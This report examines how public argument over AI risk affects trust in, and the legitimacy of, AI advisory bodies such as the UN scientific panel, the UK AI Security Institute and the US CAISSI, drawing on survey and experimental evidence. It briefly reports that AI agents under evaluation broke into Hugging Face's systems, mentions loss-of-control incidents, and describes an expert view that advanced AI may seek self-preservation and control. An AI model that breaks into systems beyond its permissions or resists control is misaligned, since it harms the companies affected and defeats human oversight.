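# How public debate about AI risk affects the legitimacy of expert advisory bodies

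## The expert bodies that advise on AI and what makes them legitimate

An expert advisory body is a group of specialists appointed by a government or an international organisation to assess evidence for decision-makers, with no power to make the decisions itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has existed since 1988, and governments have many other advisory bodies for medicines, food and nuclear safety. The first such bodies for artificial intelligence were set up between 2023 and 2026. Oversight bodies also appeared in those years, in the form of institutes, evaluators and auditors that test AI systems or check their developers. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

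All of these bodies do their work while scientists, company heads and politicians, some of whom sit on the panels, publicly contradict one another about how dangerous frontier AI is. This dispute could plausibly reduce the trust the bodies depend on, but it could also have no such effect, or the effect could depend on what people hear.

### Who the bodies are

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may do | Whom it addresses |
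|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Assess existing research on non-military AI; one report a year, plus briefs | All UN member states |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Summarise the science of general-purpose AI and its risks; no policy recommendations | Governments, chiefly those at the AI summits |
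| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Advise on enforcement, request information, send formal alerts | The Commission's AI Office, national authorities |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government | Test models with the developers' consent, publish research | Ministers, developers, other governments |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI) | US Commerce Department | Test models under voluntary agreements, help write voluntary standards | Federal agencies, industry |
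| METR and other private evaluators | Their own boards | Test models when developers grant access | Developers, and the public where they publish |

The UN AI panel has the widest constituency and very little power. The UN General Assembly set its mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest from nomination onwards. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Secretary-General António Guterres said that the forty were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Their term runs to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara at the UN's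 information centre in Washington.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In September, the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel's future after that is less certain, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at the session that opens in September 2027.

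The International AI Safety Report is older and has a less formal legal basis. It began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN AI panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so anything that damages his reputation will probably affect both the report and the panel.

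Among the advisory bodies, the EU's scientific panel has the most power. It can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, and the office enforces binding law on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026. While they serve, they may not be employed by or have a contractual relationship with a provider of such models, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

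Unlike all of these, AISI is part of a government. It is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its findings reach the prime minister. In late November 2026 its directors set out the growing risks in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to do so, and then withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report.

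Its American counterpart is in worse shape. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", after which the centre became CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* combines testing with promotion: the centre evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of AISI's), and officials had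 asked its staff to report informally to the White House. NIST lists guidance on incident response under the centre's new name, so the same article slightly overstates the case when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress asked more specifically about the missing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* notes that the centre still has a part in the government's framework for testing models before release.

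Private evaluators have no public mandate. METR, a Californian non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, works by agreement with the companies whose models it tests. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims "still rely entirely on" evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choice. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because AISI and CAISI also evaluate models, though they too depend on the companies' cooperation.

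### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standing

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, which Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguished for international institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it does have that right. An institution can easily have either kind without the other. For example, a captured panel may still be widely respected. Surveys and experiments can measure only the belief, so this report uses "legitimacy" to mean an audience's belief that a body has the right to its role, and "deserved legitimacy" to mean the body's moral right to that role.

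An advisory body doesn't rule, so its legitimacy is a smaller right, something like a right to be heard before others, to have its assessment serve as the common starting point, and to get an answer when a government decides not to follow its advice.

Trust, as distinct from legitimacy, is the willingness to rely on what a person or body says without checking it. A minister in a small country might think the UN AI panel is the right body to assess AI for the world because the General Assembly appointed it, but not trust it enough to use its chapter on cyberattacks without having her own scientists check it. An engineer might trust METR's measurements but think it absurd for a private charity to have any official say in whether a model goes on sale. Public debate could change either trust or legitimacy without changing the other, and researchers who measure "confidence in AI experts" with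 a single question can't tell which has changed.

### Where legitimacy comes from

The best-known account of what makes scientific advice effective comes from research on environmental policy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, David Cash and colleagues (2003) proposed that information is likely to influence action when the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credibility means that the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. Salience means that the information is relevant to what decision-makers need at the time. Legitimacy, in their narrower sense, is the perception that those who produced the information were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly.

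Their more useful claim is that raising one of the three usually lowers another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment. That leaves time for extensive review, but an AI report on that schedule would describe systems that nobody uses any more. So the UN AI panel reports every year and issues briefs in between, which get less scientific scrutiny. It put out its brief on the Hugging Face breach within the season, as an "advance unedited version", in the words of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Publishing quickly made the brief more salient but also made its credibility easier to attack. The EU's ban on contracts with model providers involves a similar tradeoff, because it protects the EU's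 panel from suspicion but excludes some of the people who know the models best.

Political scientists instead classify legitimacy by the stage at which it arises. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) separates input legitimacy (those affected had a say) from output legitimacy (the results serve them). *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is competent, transparent, accountable and open to outside interests. For the UN AI panel, input legitimacy depends on the open call and the Assembly's vote, throughput legitimacy on disclosure, drafting and review, and output legitimacy on whether governments get correct assessments they can use.

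Schmidt also argued that strong output can make up for weak input, and strong input for weak output. On this account, good process can make up for neither and goes mostly unnoticed, but biased or incompetent process taints both. If that carries over from the EU to expert panels, critics who attack how a panel works should do more damage than defenders can repair by praising its procedures. Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments that make binding rules, though, so this is only a hypothesis about advisers.

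David Easton's *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), like his earlier work, distinguishes specific support, which is satisfaction with what an institution has just done, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the institution itself. Diffuse support lets people put up with decisions they dislike. Courts are the standard example, since a citizen can think a ruling wrong and still think the court worth keeping. A poll taken the week after an alarming AI report mostly measures specific support, so a drop there is weak evidence of lost legitimacy. Diffuse support takes years to build. The UN AI panel first met in March 2026, so it can hardly have any yet, and an unpopular finding may hurt it more than the same finding would hurt the IPCC.

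### One panel, several audiences

The people who judge these bodies don't all want the same thing from them. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, distinguishes political legitimacy from scientific credibility. In his account, governments confer legitimacy on institutions that respond to their priorities and represent diverse national contexts, whereas credibility rests on rigour and independence from those governments. The negotiators split between these two concerns. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel. Rich countries opposed any such channel.

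No more than two members of the UN panel may share a nationality or an affiliation. For a delegate from a country without a frontier developer, this rule is much of the reason to accept the panel, because a few American and Chinese institutions would otherwise fill it. A machine-learning researcher may object to the same rule, because frontier research is concentrated in a few places and a cap on nationality must exclude some specialists whom a ranking by expertise alone would include. Governments also disagree among themselves, and the United States objected to how the UN had chosen the members.

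Most of the public will never hear of the rule. People who come across the panel on the news have to judge it by cues such as whether they recognise the speaker, whether another scientist contradicts her, or whether a politician they like has dismissed the panel. They may give more weight to Ressa's Nobel Peace Prize than to any number of papers on model evaluation, whereas the researcher would give more weight to the papers. The public's side of this example is inference, but it shows why anyone claiming that the panel has lost legitimacy needs to say with whom.

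### Why the aim is warranted trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that a fall in trust is not always damaging. Trust is valuable when people place it in those who deserve it, but trusting the dishonest or the incompetent can hurt them. The aim should be warranted trust, which matches how reliable the trusted party is and includes well-placed refusals to trust. O'Neill also insists that we always trust someone for a particular purpose, so one might sensibly rely on AISI about cyberattacks but not about the labour market.

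Suppose that 60 in 100 of a panel's forecasts come true, but its readers act as though 90 would. A public dispute that lowers their estimate to 65 leaves them better informed, while one that lowers it to 30 leaves them about as badly misled as before, now because they trust the panel too little. In a poll, both would appear as a loss of trust, and the second would just look larger.

Critics fear that CAISSI's closeness to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If the critics are right, people who start to discount CAISSI's evaluations are correcting an error, but if the critics are wrong, the country is losing one of its few sound testers. Nobody can tell which from trust figures alone. That takes independent evidence of how good the evaluations are, which is hard to get when the centre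 doesn't publish them.

### The argument over AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The debate about AI risk spread from specialists to the general public in the spring of 2023. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May hundreds of scientists and executives, including Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed such fears, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit took the warnings seriously enough to set up safety institutes.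 Political support for safety measures then weakened. In 2024 prominent researchers took opposing sides on a Californian safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and at the Paris summit of February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Within months both the British and the American institute had dropped "safety" from their names.

Early in 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, and in June President Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July, at the launch of the UN AI panel's report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's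 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Hugging Face breach came the same summer. By autumn executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. By then some 400 scientists had also signed an open letter calling for an international oversight body, and Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In an NBC exit poll at the November US midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told British MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and cited AISI as believing, though not with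 certainty, that capabilities could outrun human control, as AP reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Three rival claims

One view is that public debate erodes the legitimacy of expert bodies. People who see experts contradict each other conclude that nobody knows the answer or that everyone is selling something, and they lose trust in careful panels and careless pundits alike. On this view, a body does best to present a united position and keep its disagreements private. If the view is right, people who see more of the debate will trust the bodies less, largely regardless of what the debate is about.

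The opposite view is that debate builds legitimacy. A conclusion that has survived open criticism is worth more than one that nobody was allowed to criticize, and people who have seen the objections answered gain a reason to believe it. The UN has partly based its panel on a similar idea, since it lists "helping distinguish between hype and reality" among the panel's tasks, which assumes there are competing claims to judge. If this view is right, exposure to debate should raise trust in sound bodies, or at least help people judge which bodies to trust.

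The remaining view is that debate has no single effect, because the word covers several things that affect trust in different ways. People may hear two scientists disagree about evidence, learn that a panel member has shares in an AI company, hear their own party leader mock the panel, or remember that its last warning came to nothing. The panel's frankness about what it doesn't know, its members' campaigning and the public's part in its work may each raise or lower trust. This view is the easiest of the three to accept, but also the easiest to misuse, since "it depends" fits any result after the fact. To make it useful, its proponents need to specify in advance which of these influences do harm, which do good, and with which audience.

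## What surveys and experiments show about trust in AI scientists

All three views are about how trust changes, so it helps to know the starting level of trust. The most detailed measurements are of trust in AI scientists as a profession, not in the panels they sit on.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It uses surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania conducted with adults from a random national panel. Annenberg asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each wave had roughly 1,500 to 1,700 respondents, but Annenberg divided them between topics. In February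 2024, 779 people rated AI scientists and 776 rated scientists in general (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023*, 2024).

Respondents judged thirteen statements, which the researchers grouped into five factors: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more favourable, even for statements worded as criticisms.

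| Factor | What respondents judged | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| | Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Don't feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| | Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
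| | Don't cut corners to get grants and publish | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiasedness | Give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| | Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Catch mistakes through peer review | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| | Act to prevent further fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
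| Benefit | Have benefited the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| | Have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored below scientists in general on every statement. Their overall score was significantly lower than either comparison group's, and it didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025. The gaps on self-correction were small, so people don't seem to think AI research is much worse than other research at catching its own errors.

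Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall score to worry about unintended consequences. This explanation clearly holds within the prudence factor, where AI scientists trail scientists in general by 0.52 on the statement about unintended consequences and by about 0.1 or less on the other two. It is less convincing across all thirteen statements, because the gap on trustworthiness is 0.59 and the gaps on shared values and personal benefit are about as large as the one on consequences.

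The statement about consequences is also a poor test of whether people trust AI scientists. In February 2024, 59% of respondents agreed that the work of AI scientists creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones, compared with 35% for science in general. Some of them presumably think AI scientists are reckless. But a member of the UN AI panel could agree too, since the panel warned in its first report that safeguards can't keep pace with the technology.

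Another survey suggests that fear of AI and distrust of science are largely separate. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 69.5% of whom expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. The survey also measured how far each person accepts science as a source of knowledge and scientists as participants in public decisions. Among people who scored high on this measure, 48.4% put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society, compared with 52.9% of those who scored low. The same measure strongly predicted support for federal funding of AI research (62.2% of high scorers against 32.0% of low scorers), so its weak link with perceived risk isn't just the result of a bad measure. Many people who trust science may therefore already agree with a panel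 that says AI is dangerous.

### Undecided on trust, more decided on bias

Many people have no view on whether AI scientists are trustworthy, which the averages don't show. In a February 2024 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, 27% disagreed and 45% did neither. For scientists in general, the figures were 55%, 15% and 30%. Agreement was 27 points lower for AI scientists, while disagreement was 12 points higher and indecision 15 points higher. People who haven't formed an opinion are probably easier to sway in either direction, so public debate could affect trust in AI experts more than trust in better-known kinds of scientist.

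More people had an opinion about bias, and most of those opinions were unfavorable to AI scientists. Only 23% agreed that AI scientists give the public unbiased conclusions, while 38% disagreed. For scientists in general, 43% agreed and 23% disagreed. Perceived bias looks like the more serious weakness for an advisory body, because it directly undermines legitimacy as Cash and colleagues define it.

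Ideology had little to do with how people rated AI scientists. The average difference between liberals and conservatives was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, but for AI scientists it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. By 2025 ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the US, "at least not yet". The caveat was sensible, because Americans' views on regulating AI already differed by party in 2026.

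Media habits were also a weak predictor of ratings of AI scientists. Together with ideology, they explained about 7% of the variation in those ratings in 2025, compared with 38% for scientists in general. These results don't rule out an effect of media debate about AI on trust. Annenberg recorded media habits in early 2023, before most of the argument over AI risk, and it recorded which outlets people used but not what they had heard about AI.

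Newer Annenberg surveys don't update these results. Annenberg repeated the five-factor questions in February 2026, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) covers vaccine scientists and scientists in general. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two more polls from that year, on the technology, its regulation and data centres. The latest of these scores for AI scientists therefore date from February 2025, before the Mythos warning, the Hugging Face breach and the UN AI panel's first report.

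### How the figures compare with trust in science and in tech leaders

Trust in science has fallen worldwide since the pandemic. In the countries that the Wellcome Global Monitor covered before, during and after the pandemic, 77% of people had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's Jason Gale. Wellcome, the London health-research foundation behind the survey, says it covers more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. The 2020 figure comes from an unusual time, since the interviews ran from August 2020 to February 2021, according to Lab Online's *Public trust in scientists rose during the pandemic*. Between 2020 and 2025, strong trust fell by 16 points among people struggling financially and by 10 among those living comfortably.

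*Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in October 2025 were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. Confidence had already fallen to about its present level by December 2021, a year before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The October 2025 survey included 5,111 people (Pew Research Center, 2026).

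Americans have far less confidence in tech executives. In November 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans had confidence in the leaders of technology companies. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence, and 22% had none at all. Pew said confidence in tech leaders was lower than in the other groups in the survey, but *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1, put elected officials at 32%, a difference within the margin of error.

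The surveys measured different things, so these numbers don't show that AI scientists are trusted less than tech executives.

| Survey | Who or what people judged | What counts as a positive answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 2024 | AI scientists | Agrees that they are trustworthy | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 2024 | AI scientists | Trusts them at least a moderate amount to act in the best interest of people like the respondent | 46% |
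| Kennedy and Kikuchi, October 2025 | Scientists | At least a fair amount of confidence that they act in the public's best interests | 77% |
| Pew Research Center, November 2026 | Leaders of technology companies | At least a fair amount of confidence that they act in the public's best interests | 33% |
| Gale, on Wellcome's 2025 survey | Science, in many countries | At least some trust | 72% |

Annenberg's two figures for AI scientists, 28% and 46%, come from the same panel in the same week. They probably differ mainly because people could answer "neither agree nor disagree" to the statement about trustworthiness, and 45% did, while the question about best interests had no middle option. The 18-point difference may come largely from the form of the question, yet it is larger than most of the changes over time that make headlines.

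When Annenberg asked in February 2024 whom people trusted to act in their interest, 72% trusted scientists at least a moderate amount, 65% climate scientists, 46% AI scientists and 37% business leaders. AI scientists were much closer to business leaders than to other scientists. Many AI scientists work for large companies, and respondents may have pictured those rather than professors or government evaluators. Trust in an AI panel could depend on whether people see its members as scientists or as executives, but nobody has measured that with these questions.

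### Experiments with warnings about AI

Surveys like these describe opinion but can't show how a public warning affects the people who hear it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection by Gebru and others that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British).

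Three of the four groups read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for each group. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

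Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. The only sign that the headlines distracted participants from immediate harms was in the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This drop did not appear in the third experiment.

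This removes one reason for a panel to avoid discussing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show how discussing them affects trust. Hoes and Gilardi measured nineteen outcomes across the experiments, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but not trust in experts or expert bodies. Participants also saw headlines that all agreed with each other, whereas in the real debate people contradict each other. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly notes that the result leaves open how narratives about catastrophic risk affect institutions and expertise.

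The other study comes closer to a real debate but is much weaker. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk the same questions before and after the event. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. He spoke for 13 minutes on why such AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections and questions for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn.

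About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although most people didn't change their answer. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

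Confidence in these estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It should have fallen if hearing objections convinced people that nobody knows the answer. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator. A moderator raising objections is also a much milder form of disagreement than a rival scientist who thinks the speaker is wrong.

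Neither study measured trust in a panel, and beliefs about risk are not a safe basis for inferring it. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI might trust the UN AI panel more because it gave the same warning, or less if they decide that AI scientists made the problem and shouldn't be the ones to assess it.

### The missing evidence on the bodies themselves

None of the figures above is about the UN AI panel, the International AI Safety Report, AISI or CAISSI, though a poll on one of them may exist elsewhere. The closest polls cover other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer of 2026 that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which shows a demand for oversight but not whom people would trust to provide it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how often people can trust AI-generated information, and YouGov's *How trustworthy, in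 general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covers the heads of major AI companies.

Surveys about health agencies offer a model for measuring trust in AI scientists directly. In February 2026, Annenberg asked Americans about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health by name, with separate questions about the agencies' staff and leaders. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports that people had significantly more confidence in the career scientists than in the leaders to provide trustworthy information. Asking the same pair of questions about CAISSI would help show whether people distinguish its engineers from the White House.

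Most respondents wouldn't know what they were judging. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites earlier research in which Americans were unable to recognise even the National Institutes of Health. A panel that first met in March 2026 is surely less well known, and a poll about it would mostly measure feelings about the UN or about AI. Pollsters could describe the panel first, but the wording would affect the answers. Surveying the officials and negotiators who receive the panel's reports would probably be more useful, since they know what it is and can decide to ignore it.

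### Why a fall in trust would not identify its cause

Even a good series of polls on an AI panel would not show what caused any fall in trust. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67% of Americans agreed that scientists in general are trustworthy in February 2023, and only 55% did in February 2024. The pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit all came between those two polls, but the timing alone does not show that the AI debate caused the drop.

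But the question was about all scientists, and nothing in the survey connects the answers to AI. The later figures don't fit that explanation either. Agreement was 59% in November 2024, 52% in February 2025 and 55% in February 2026. The last figure is the same as two years earlier, even though the argument over AI had continued throughout.

A fall in trust might also be part of a wider decline. Rachyl Jones's *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (2026) reports on a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which trust fell across nearly every kind of institution, including education, health care and financial services. If trust in AISI fell by three points in a year when trust in hospitals and banks fell as much, there would be little reason to look for a cause specific to AI.

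It is hard to tell whether public debate lowers trust, because the same events can cause both debate and distrust. The Hugging Face breach gave people something to argue about and a reason to doubt that anyone had AI under control, so trust could have fallen even without any debate. Distrust can also lead to more criticism, because critics may find it easier to attack a body that people already distrust.

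By the same reasoning, stable trust wouldn't show that debate is harmless. Vaccine scientists have faced repeated attacks, including false claims that vaccines contain microchips. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Americans trusted them at least a moderate amount in February 2026, and 70% trusted scientists in general that much. The attacks may have had no effect, or trust might have been higher without them.

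Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and comparing their trust in an AI advisory panel with their trust in, say, a food regulator. If trust in both fell equally, the AI debate would be an unlikely cause. They could also compare people who followed the debate with people who didn't, but the two groups probably differed before the debate began. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning some people to hear only from the panel and others to hear from its critics as well.

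## What people infer when experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it close to zero. Anyone who heard only these two might conclude that AI researchers know nothing about the subject, or that at least one of the two isn't really an expert. Whether either conclusion is reasonable depends on how typical their views are among AI researchers and on how hard the question is.

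### How far AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes both estimates and reports a survey of less prominent researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published a paper on AI or worked in machine learning for at least a year, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

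The survey answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own and tended to think that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and worried more about catastrophe. So part of the dispute is about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. The survey came before the Hugging Face breach, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

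Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because researchers who find the risks implausible have little reason to read about them. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the view that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism.

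The survey is also too small to support many conclusions about particular groups. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. The gap is wide, but every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey.

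In a larger study, experts also disagreed about which AI risks were most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons in between. When the experts chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most over the next five years, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

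Two experts could agree on the probability of every harm and still name different top threes, which can make their field seem divided over what to worry about. On the study's five-point scale of severity, the five risks with the highest averages were almost equal, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49. On average, the experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carry on as they are. An average can hide a wide spread of opinion, but a journalist could fairly use this study for a story about experts who disagree or one about experts who are alarmed.

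### A worked example

Suppose a newcomer thinks a field is equally likely to be good, with each expert right 90% of the time, or poor, with each right 60% of the time. She asks two experts a yes-or-no question, and they answer independently.

The two experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens 18% of the time in a good field (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 48% of the time in a poor one (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If they disagree, the chance that the field is good falls 23 points, from 50% to 27%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48). If they agree, which is twice as common, it rises only 11 points, to 61%.

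Suppose the question is so hard that experts in a good field are right 60% of the time and those in a poor field 55%. They disagree 48% of the time in the good field and 49.5% in the poor one, so a disagreement lowers the chance that the field is good only to 49%. It would take about 32 disagreements, each on a separate question of this kind, to lower that chance as much as one disagreement on the easier question.

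Experts in a good field facing the hard question and experts in a poor field facing the easier one are both right 60% of the time. The two groups disagree among themselves equally often, so nobody can tell them apart from the disagreement alone. People have to rely on their own view of how hard the question is, and if they think it's easy, they will blame the experts.

The example also helps separate belief in the claim, trust in the scientist and support for the institution, which are often confused. If one expert says yes and the other says no, the newcomer has no reason to change her mind about the answer, because that split is equally likely whichever answer is true. But she has a reason to trust the experts less. A public dispute about AI could therefore lower trust in AI scientists without changing how much people fear AI.

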